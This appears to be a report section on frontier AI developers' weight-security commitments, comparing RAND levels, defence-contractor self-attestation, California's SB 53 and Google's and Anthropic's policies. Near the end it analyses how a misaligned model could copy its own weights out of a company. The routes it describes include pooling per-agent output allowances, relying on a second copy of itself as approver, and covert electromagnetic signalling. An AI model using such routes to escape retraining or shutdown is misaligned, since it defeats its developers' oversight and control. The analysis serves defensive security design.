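US defence contracting is the closest tested case of companies promising to meet an outside security standard with little checking. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the Defense Department changed its contract rules in 2016 to require compliance with NIST SP 800-171. This standard has 110 requirements and is also on RAND's SL3 list. The contractors' promise was therefore detailed and legally binding, but the department mostly took their word that they had kept it.

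| Date | What changed | Who judged compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Contracts required NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor |
| September 2020 | The department issued a rule under which contractors must file a score, with a maximum of 110 | Mostly the contractor; the government assessed some |
| October 2024 | The department published the CMMC rule, with outside assessment for many contractors | Outside assessors, once the requirement took effect |
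| November 2025 | The first phase of CMMC began | The contractor |
| July 2026 | The department suspended the second phase, due on 10 November 2026 | The contractor; the government still assesses some |

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) checked whether contractors had the protections they had promised. The auditors started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that held contracts worth at least $1 million. Many of the 26 did not hold relevant information on their own networks or had expired contracts, so the auditors examined nine of them, plus one contractor from an earlier audit. They found deficiencies in basic protections, such as multifactor authentication, strong passwords and the repair of known flaws.

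The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so the results do not show how common such gaps were. More importantly, the department's own contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the standard, before or after they won a contract. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents, including the theft of data.

A later audit of research contractors found similar problems. Five lacked automated controls on removable storage, and two did not encrypt workstation hard drives. The DoD Office of Inspector General again attributed the gaps to contracting officers who had not verified compliance.

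Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), contractors had to score themselves and file the result, while government staff assessed some of them more thoroughly. John Ellis, an official at the agency responsible for those assessments, said that only 25 percent of the companies it had assessed in recent years complied with SP 800-171, according to PubKGroup. Claims of compliance therefore often failed when someone checked them, though the agency gave priority to some companies, so the figure is not an estimate for all contractors.

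The Department of Defense announced CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors, in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation". Under the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contractors with the least sensitive information would assess themselves against 15 requirements. Many of those with more sensitive information would need an outside assessor to check 110 requirements every three years. At the top level, government assessors would check another 24. The department expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment, but only 135 such assessments in the first year and 673 in the second.

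The outside assessments never became a general requirement, and on 13 July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, suspended them pending a review. According to its *About CMMC*, the programme may for now require only self-assessments, at its two lower levels. A developer can now look up the top-level measures that RAND's SL3 list left to the future, but the programme does not currently require any contractor to pass the government assessment that goes with them.

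Cost was a major reason for the suspension. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that compliance can cost a small company about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of companies are similar, meeting the standard and self-assessing account for about two-thirds of the larger sum, and the outside assessment adds the rest.

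SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the pause. Many were contractors who would have had to pay. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has an interest in their work, said there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about audits of AI companies, where an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and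 medium-term reforms in October 2026.

In a 2026 survey that MeriTalk describes, US defense contractors reported higher self-assessment scores than before but less confidence in them, and only 67 percent had submitted a score. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* covers the same problem.

Many of these contractors are small companies with few security staff, protecting the government's information. Leading AI developers have large security teams and are protecting their own most valuable asset, so they have more reason to protect it well. They also number only about a dozen, so outside assessment would be far easier to organise than for 8,350 contractors. But the contractors had made a binding promise to meet 110 specific requirements, and their self-assessments still concealed basic failures. Google and Anthropic only recommend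 the RAND levels they cite, and those levels are harder to check.

### Estimates of the level developers have reached

Published estimates of developers' actual security rely on the views of people with inside knowledge. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and others were at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies on security, and called this a personal estimate, since companies do not publish the information.

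The table compares this with the later Financial Times story on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is another source on the company, but it is a self-assessment.

| Estimate | Companies | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most frontier developers | Finishing SL2, moving towards SL3 | Personal assessment by someone who works with the companies |
| Financial Times, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below level 3 | Two unnamed people familiar with the matter |

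The two estimates are consistent, since a company finishing SL2 in 2025 could have been close to SL3 a year later. But neither comes with test results or a list of measures that others could check. It is also unclear whether the sources meant RAND's goals or its measures. Thiergart's description of companies finishing one level and doing some of the next suggests the measures, which can be completed one at a time. If so, a company "at SL3" may have most of the listed protections without anyone having shown that they would stop a criminal group.

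### What a citation means under California's Senate Bill 53

An investigator with legal powers could find out more than the public can. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework from developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing. The framework must describe the developer's approach to standards and industry best practices, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft and modification by insiders or outsiders. The developer may leave out of the published version details whose disclosure would harm security, but it must explain the removal and keep the full text for five years.

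Lawyers describe the duty on standards in different ways. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that developers who do not follow global standards and best practices must report publicly how they fall short. The law's wording is softer, since a developer must say only how it "approaches" incorporating them. A developer could plausibly comply by explaining that it considered ISO 27001 and decided not to use it.

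Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The maximum fine equals RAND's upper budget for a single SL3-strength attack, so one realistic test of a developer's security could cost as much as the fine for failing to provide that security.

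No court appears to have ruled yet on what counts as failing to comply with a framework. The answer would depend largely on the wording around the citation. The table gives plausible readings of five such wordings.

| Wording in the framework | What might count as a breach |
|---|---|
| "We recommend RAND SL3 for the industry" | Probably nothing about the developer's own security |
| "Our security will be generally aligned with RAND SL3" | Security so weak that no reasonable reader would call it aligned |
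| "We will meet the goal of RAND SL3" | Proof that a criminal group or an insider would probably succeed; one theft might not be enough |
| "We will apply every measure on RAND's SL3 list" | A single missing measure |
| "We will keep our ISO 27001 certificate" | Letting the certificate lapse |

To enforce the third wording, the Attorney General would need the kind of expert evidence on which RAND's own experts disagreed. The fourth and fifth wordings are much easier to enforce, though a developer could keep either promise and still be vulnerable to theft. It is also unclear how to count violations. A developer that stays below SL3 for a year while running three models might have committed one violation, three, or one for each day.

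A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about how the developer is carrying out its framework. This could apply to a company like Larch if it implied that its certificate covered the training cluster. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and Larch could reply that its sentence was literally true.

Developers can also change their commitments. National Law Review notes that they must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of any material change. A developer that expects to miss SL3 can therefore lower its commitment to SL2 beforehand, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons.

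## What remains when a benchmark is adopted only in part

A developer can promise less without lowering the level it cites. Google has altered one of RAND's levels and attached conditions to the others. Anthropic excluded a group of insiders from the attackers its own standard covers, and its strictest security promises now depend on what its competitors do.

### Google's Security Level 2+

Google's "Security Level 2+" addresses nearly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but the two levels have different requirements for companies. The table compares both with SL2, the baseline for 2+.

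| | RAND SL2 | Google's 2+ | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Opportunistic professional hackers | The same, plus insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| Expected result | Can likely thwart most of them | As SL2 for opportunistic hackers; none stated for the others | Can likely thwart them |
| Staff | Takes no account of insiders | May add an insider-risk team, and background and identity checks for people with sensitive access | Background checks on all employees, and screening every six months for those with sensitive access |
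| Testing | An accredited outside firm | May add simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries | An elite outside team that starts with the company's code and employee credentials |
| Access to the weights | Weights only on servers, behind encryption and strong logins | Google's examples add nothing | One of three restricted interfaces, caps on headcount and output, and several people's approval for any full copy |
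| Tampering with training data | Outside the level's purpose | May add reviews of the data | Outside the level's purpose |

The biggest gap is in control over access to the weights. Google's examples for 2+ involve vetting people with access, isolating untrusted inputs, searching for intruders and responding to incidents around the clock. A company could apply all of these examples and still let one trusted engineer copy the weights.

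Background checks do little to protect against an engineer who is blackmailed after being hired. A response team might catch the theft in progress, but at 10 gigabits per second, a 1-terabyte file takes only about 13 minutes to transfer.

The examples are also optional, since Google writes only that 2+ "may include" them. Elsewhere in the framework, Google counts background checks among its existing "baseline controls", so that example may add nothing to what it already does. Google also judges that these controls are enough to deal with insider misuse at its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. Misuse is different from theft, but some of the same employees could do either.

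Google's altered level, 2+, improves on plain SL2, but RAND's test of success does not cover the insiders Google added as attackers, so nobody could show that a company had failed to protect against them.

Google stops short of SL3 at the weapons threshold because it considers the likely weapon-makers unlikely to mount an OC3 theft. Besides the risk that thieves sell the model, this reasoning has the problem that OC3 also includes a single insider with far fewer resources than a criminal group. An extremist group with little money and one sympathetic employee at an AI company would fall into that class. Some groups that seek such weapons have recruited skilled professionals. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members.

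The reason also fits poorly with the measures Google added. Google has little need for extra protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders if the likely weapon-makers can't mount an OC3 theft, and if they can, RAND recommends SL3. Google may have compromised because SL3's limits on access would slow down researchers every day. It makes that argument for cyberattacks and manipulation, but not for weapons.

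### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access

In May 2025, Anthropic kept the name of its ASL-3 Security Standard but narrowed the range of attackers it had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

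In a footnote, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on such a system is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department is a "basic" risk.

| Attacker | RAND SL3 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 |
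|---|---|---|
| Criminal hacking groups | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered | Excluded |
| State programme using broad, untargeted methods | Covered only within OC3's limits | Covered |
| State programme that targets the company | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Excluded |

RAND's OC3 insider starts with significant access, so Anthropic excluded the people RAND had in mind. The main text of Anthropic's policy still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and its summary described the standard as protection against non-state attackers. Readers who missed the footnote would have assumed the standard covered an engineer acting alone. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

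Anthropic explains the exclusion in the changelog of its current policy. On weapons, it worries mainly about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thinks is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets around a model's refusals) than from theft. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the risk much. On AI research, it argues that the danger comes from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

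The first argument leaves out what a thief can do with the weights. An employee who posts them online gives everyone a model without working safeguards. Anthropic can't take the weights back after that, whereas it can usually patch a jailbreak.

Anthropic's explanation leaves out the figures needed to judge whether the number of employees is small enough. Suppose 200 people can access the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2 percent a year. At 1 in 1,000 per person, it is about 18 percent. If only 20 people could access the weights, these figures would fall to about 0.2 and 2 percent.

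Version 2.2 still required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If the argument about AI research is correct and theft hardly matters at that threshold, Anthropic had little reason to require protection from outside thieves either.

In posts that month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement just before it had to meet it, and that outsiders didn't know what share of employees could get the access in question. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic could not yet show that its weights were safe from those employees. Under version 2.2, a company in that position would have had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights.

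The exclusion narrowed what Anthropic promised, but it is less clear that it narrowed what the company did. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic had described an insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and a process in which several people approve access to weights. These measures also work against employees with access. In the footnote, Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

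Anthropic has since retired version 2.2, but version 3.4 still uses ASL-3 as the minimum for both weapons thresholds. A reader who equates ASL-3 with RAND SL3 would overestimate how much protection against insiders that minimum requires.

### Google's fallback clauses

Fallback clauses let Google proceed without its recommended security level, mainly when its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or when the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

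The clause on other developers doesn't specify which ones. Matching the most secure rival would be demanding, while matching the least secure might require very little. Google would also need to know how well its rivals protect their models, which they rarely disclose.

Google makes a better argument in a separate passage on adjusting the levels, where it says it may recommend less security if its model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. This reasoning is weaker when the other model is available only through a company's online service, because its weights may be poorly protected but not yet stolen.

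The clause on open release exists because a company can't protect weights from theft after publishing them. But Google sets no test for weighing the benefits of release against the risks. It would still have to find that its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That would be difficult for a model past the weapons threshold, because anyone could train away its safeguards once the weights were public.

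These clauses leave the recommended level as a default. An outsider who learned that Google had secured a model only at SL2 when the framework recommended SL3 couldn't conclude that Google had departed from the framework, because Google might have judged SL2 adequate on other grounds.

### Whether security helps only if everyone adopts it

Google and Anthropic defend their conditions by pointing to the rest of the industry. Google writes that its recommended levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. A thief who can't break into one company can try another that has a similar model.

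A simple calculation shows how far this argument holds. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, thefts are independent, and one theft does as much harm as several. One company improves its security and cuts its chance of theft from 20 to 5 percent.

| Chance that each of the other four loses its weights | Chance of at least one theft before | Chance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
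| 0% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 5% | 35% | 23% | 12 points |
| 20% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
| 50% | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

Google is right that one company's effort achieves little if its rivals are very insecure. But if the rivals are as secure as the company was at the start, the improvement still prevents 6 points of risk, compared with 15 if they were perfectly secure. The first row also applies to a company that is the only one with such a model, since it gets the full benefit whatever its rivals do.

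Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reason to continue development before security reaches SL4, but a much weaker reason not to build SL4 security while development continues.

Besides its promise to delay if it is alone in having a model past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits itself to act in two other situations that depend on competitors:

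- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's conditions can require it to raise its security to match competitors, while Google's clause can allow lower security for the same reason. But Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the case where several companies have such models and at least one protects them poorly, which is also where its argument about rivals setting the pace is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

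### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's conditions took on practical importance in November 2026, when the company said it had met its threshold for automated research. To meet this threshold under the policy, either a company's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through Anthropic's securities filings and other documents.

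| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Research had accelerated by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Securities filing | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
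| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August judgement was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

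Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write the ASL-4 Security Standard it still lacked before training or deploying a model past the matching threshold. Version 3.4 replaces that requirement with a recommendation and a company plan.

| Subject | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | A strong argument that theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even for groups backed by leading states; probably security near SL4 | "Moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |
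| Insiders | Even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing catastrophe | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats and worrying behaviour |
| Outside checks | Ideally, third parties decide whether the safety argument is adequate | Risk reports with review by at least one outside expert party |

Anthropic could carry out its whole plan and still be below SL4. A research project can end without producing a usable defence, and logs may reveal a theft of the weights only after it has happened. The recommendation on insiders is far stricter than ASL-3 because it covers the people with access whom Anthropic excluded from that standard in 2025, but the company doesn't commit to meeting it either.

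By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the plan's moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed another part of the plan, an internal system for finding jailbreaks, in October. That system tests safeguards against misuse but doesn't make the weights harder to steal. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Anthropic said missing its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it. That consequence is reputational, whereas version 2.2 provided for restrictions on deployment and training.

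The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that moving away from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly in February, nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold, but it still replaced the requirement before the requirement could apply.

Neither the August report nor the November filing turned the recommendation into a commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security in less than a page, in an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models, next to sections on sandboxing and code review. Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met, so its policy did not clearly require it to compare its security with SL4.

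In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. It also warned that, as AI does more of the company's work, people may lose the ability to understand and control some processes. None of the statements Zinner quotes from the filing promises SL4. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current, so SL4 remained a recommendation.

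Anthropic already has at least one model that a thief could obtain only from the company's own systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it but does not protect it from theft.

The other threshold at which Anthropic recommends security near SL4, on new chemical and biological weapons, also changed in 2026. Until May it covered models that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, but it now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report found that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but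 do not meet the new threshold. The recommended security level stayed the same, but Anthropic's models probably would have triggered it under the old wording. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to match the danger better.

If Anthropic removes important information from the public risk report on a model that it has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. It is unclear whether any current model triggers this rule, because Anthropic based its November decision on models it expects to build.

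Anthropic's next risk report is due by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last. If the company directly addresses its own recommendation there, readers will learn for the first time how it rates its security against SL4.

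## Whether the benchmarks cover state attackers and AI systems

For models that could automate AI research, Google and Anthropic recommend security near RAND's SL4, the lowest level that aims to stop intelligence services. Most of the other benchmarks that developers cite don't specify which attackers to defend against, so citing them shows little about defence against states. RAND's scale covers states, but it treats every attacker as a team of people with a budget. AI agents can now do much of an attacker's work, and a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company.

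### Which benchmarks name an attacker

Under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, each company decides which attackers to plan for. NIST SP 800-53 doesn't specify attackers either. Its baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do, so two organisations with the same impact rating start from the same controls, even if one mainly faces vandals and the other a foreign intelligence service.

NIST covers state attackers in a separate publication, SP 800-172, which supplements the contractor rules on RAND's SL3 list. NIST wrote the 2021 edition to protect against the "advanced persistent threat", an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, associates such attackers with states like China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In May 2026 NIST replaced the 2021 edition with *Enhanced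 Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, by Pillitteri and Ross.

SP 800-172 would still be an awkward benchmark for model weights. Federal agencies write its requirements into contracts to protect sensitive government information on contractors' systems, and NIST limits them to information associated with a critical programme or high-value asset. Weights usually belong to the developer, so it would have to apply the requirements to them on its own initiative. It would also have to choose which ones to apply, since Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select them all. The US Defense Department, for example, took 24 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition for the top tier of its certification scheme. If a developer wrote only "aligned with SP 800-172", readers could not tell which edition or which requirements it meant.

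| Benchmark | Attacker | What a citation shows about defence against states |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001, SOC 2 | Whichever the company plans for | Nothing, unless the company publishes its risk assessment |
| NIST SP 800-53 | None | Little, even at the high baseline |
| NIST SP 800-172 | Advanced persistent threats, with no team size or budget | The company had states in mind, but readers still need its list of requirements |
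| RAND SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | The company aims to stop most of them |
| RAND SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | The company could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The same intelligence service can mount either a standard or a top-priority operation. SL4 therefore offers good protection only while no leading state makes the company's weights one of its top targets. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted a standard for SL5, say a primary reason for an AI company to adopt that level is that it is close to fully automating research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from research inside the company, and states have strong incentives to steal the model or keep rivals from getting it.

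If Thiergart and colleagues are right about the incentives, the security level Google and Anthropic recommend is one step too low. Google doesn't explain why it stops at SL4, but the most likely reason is that no company can reach SL5 yet.

### Why a company cannot reach SL5 alone

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, later proposed a US government programme in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which describes much of what companies lack.

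- **Buildings.** No existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Staff checks.** Screening employees thoroughly enough may require changes to employment law. Nevo points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent.
- **Hardware.** The US government has technology that resists tampering and limits tell-tale emissions, but it has not shared some of it with industry.
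- **Tests.** Commercial testers can't imitate a state's methods. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises run by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, using unknown software flaws and physical intrusion.

Companies also have weak incentives to pay for the parts they could build themselves. Nevo notes that a developer loses no profit in peacetime if a foreign state plants a backdoor in its model for use in a future war. A developer also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

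Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement on SL5 in February 2026, when it replaced its binding security standards with recommendations. It used the quotation to illustrate that the safeguards for its higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

The quotation is accurate, but it explains only part of Anthropic's decision. RAND was describing SL5, whereas Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. The finding is therefore a good reason not to promise SL5 but a much weaker one not to promise SL4. Anthropic can reply that it had never defined its own higher levels in detail and that they might have required SL5. Its other reasons included the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation.

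There is less evidence on whether a company can reach SL4 alone. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures SL4 requires, and no developer has publicly shown that it meets the level. Google's willingness to accept high costs at SL4 suggests that it thinks the level is achievable.

### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 of NIST's families. For each control, the draft repeats NIST's general text, then fills in some of the blanks or adds guidance for AI companies.

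| Control | What NIST asks for | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve the actions that the organisation chooses | At least one person with the highest staff clearance takes part in approving any operation on the weights |
| Preventing exfiltration | Stop information from leaving, and test this at intervals the organisation chooses | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights |
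| Authorised software | Only listed programs may run | Staff can't write and run code interactively beside the weights; they must test and sign it elsewhere first |
| Unescorted access | Only people with suitable authorisation enter alone | Only staff with the highest clearance enter without an escort, and two must always be present |
| Varied technology | Use different technologies for components the organisation chooses | Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between sites |
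| Hardware separation | Keep chosen parts of a system apart | AI chips deny the host computer access to sensitive memory, even if an attacker controls the host |

Limiting outgoing data is a general control, but the draft's version is demanding. The most sensitive weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Even if an attacker gets in undetected, the hardware limit should make copying the weights take too long to be useful.

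Thiergart and colleagues don't set a speed for this limit. As a rough estimate, if a company wants the theft of a 1-terabyte model to take at least five years, the enclave can send out at most about 50 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,600 tokens of plain text. If a thief could use a compressed copy a tenth of that size, the limit would have to fall to 5 kilobits per second, or about 160 tokens, which is less than three copies of the model would produce at 60 tokens per second each.

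The method therefore works best when a model is very large and the company needs little output from it. The draft suggests ways to send out less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

The enclaves would also change how companies train models. Each enclave must be in a single building and can't be networked directly to another, so companies would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites. They speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of updates a day.

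The SL5 task force chose controls that take years to prepare. It wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can't wait until a dangerous model exists to start preparing, because chipmakers must build the security features into a chip's design before manufacturing it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory.

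Meeting the building requirements also takes a long time. The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material, which generally prohibit windows and require shielding against radio leaks. Racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

The draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls a high-security organisation needs, which later versions should add from existing government baselines. Some of its requirements may also be unachievable. It requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They are also unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough.

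Under the draft, a company could also certify its own buildings, with its chief security officer or site security manager taking the place of the government accreditor. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. An outsider would have to trust the company on one of the most basic requirements of SL5.

### NIST's own overlays for AI

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 for AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five cases, including generative AI, AI agents and security controls for developers. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

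The overlay for developers could eventually give companies something more specific to cite than the whole SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the overlay as a mapping between SP 800-53 and NIST's guidance on secure software development and misuse risk.

So far NIST has shown only an early outline of a different overlay, which covers predictive AI, with examples such as forecasting machine repairs and screening job applicants. In January, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first drafts by the middle of the year and finish the series in 2027, but by 20 October it had posted no public draft on the project's page. The outline includes the same exfiltration control that the SL5 draft turns into a hardware limit, but NIST planned to change only the control's explanatory discussion.

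The finished overlays may not be aimed at state attackers. NIST starts from a list of attack types rather than from attackers with particular resources. It also assumes that the organisation already has SP 800-53's moderate baseline, though it said it would reconsider this assumption. RAND's SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, which is considerably stricter than that baseline. NIST says the overlays will be voluntary, so a developer would still have to promise to follow one.

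### Models that copy themselves

RAND designed its scale for theft by people. But a model with aims its developer did not intend might try to copy its own weights to an outside server, where the developer could no longer retrain it or shut it down. Google writes that its security measures also protect against this, but concedes that RAND did not design the scale with this threat in mind.

Google is partly right. Slowing down anyone moving model weights works against any thief, but measures that rely on knowing an employee's history do nothing against an AI system.

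| Measure on RAND's SL3 list | Against an employee | Against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks and regular screening | May reveal a motive or outside pressure | No effect; the company would have to test the model's behaviour instead |
| Several people approve any full copy | The thief needs accomplices or must deceive the approvers | Works if the approvers are people who understand the request |
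| Output limit of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month | One person needs years to extract a model | Depends on how the company counts its AI agents |

The output limit could fail if a company gives each AI agent the monthly gigabyte that RAND suggests for a person. RAND allows at most 100 people to use this kind of interface, but a company could stay within that cap while running 1,000 agents for its researchers. Together, those agents could send out a 100-gigabyte compressed model in about three days. The company could prevent this by giving all its agents one shared allowance.

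Approval rules have a similar weakness. If two employees each independently have a 1 percent chance of agreeing to a theft, both will agree about once in 10,000 cases. But two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so a second copy's approval may add almost no protection. At least one approver should be a person, or a system unlikely to share the model's faults.

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against states to help against these models too, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for them. Some of its controls would still be useful. For example, it requires experiments written by AI to run in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, and it includes shielded racks partly because an advanced model might use electromagnetic signals to communicate secretly.

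Even perfect weight security would leave other dangers, because a model can do harm while its weights stay inside the company. The model could sabotage research or weaken the security software it helps to write. Google addresses these risks mainly by monitoring models and limiting what they may do. It keeps these measures separate from the security levels it takes from RAND.

### What AI agents do to an attacker's budget

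RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money. OC3, for example, has ten professionals and $1 million. AI agents let attackers do more with the same resources, and Nevo expects the agents to strengthen attackers who have little money or skill.

Further evidence for this, besides the Frontier Model Forum's testimony on software flaws, came in August 2026, when eWeek reported that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The report is evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't show how often attackers succeed with it. It is not publicly known how much AI has reduced the cost of stealing model weights.

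If AI agents could do 80 percent of the work in a $1 million operation at a twentieth of the human cost, the operation would cost $240,000. A company that had already promised SL3 could then be in any of three positions, depending on exactly what it promised.

| What the company promised | Effect of cheaper attacks |
|---|---|
| To stop whatever $1 million can buy | The attacker can afford about four times as much work, so the company must improve its security to keep its promise |
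| To stop the equivalent of ten professionals without AI | The promise is no harder to keep, but more groups can afford such an attack |
| To apply RAND's SL3 measures | The company still complies, but some measures protect it less |

RAND's wording allows both versions of the goal, because it describes an operation by the size of a comparable team and also by a budget. Developers who cite the goal instead of the measures argue that the goal stays current without being updated. That is true only if readers judge the attacker by what the budget can buy today.

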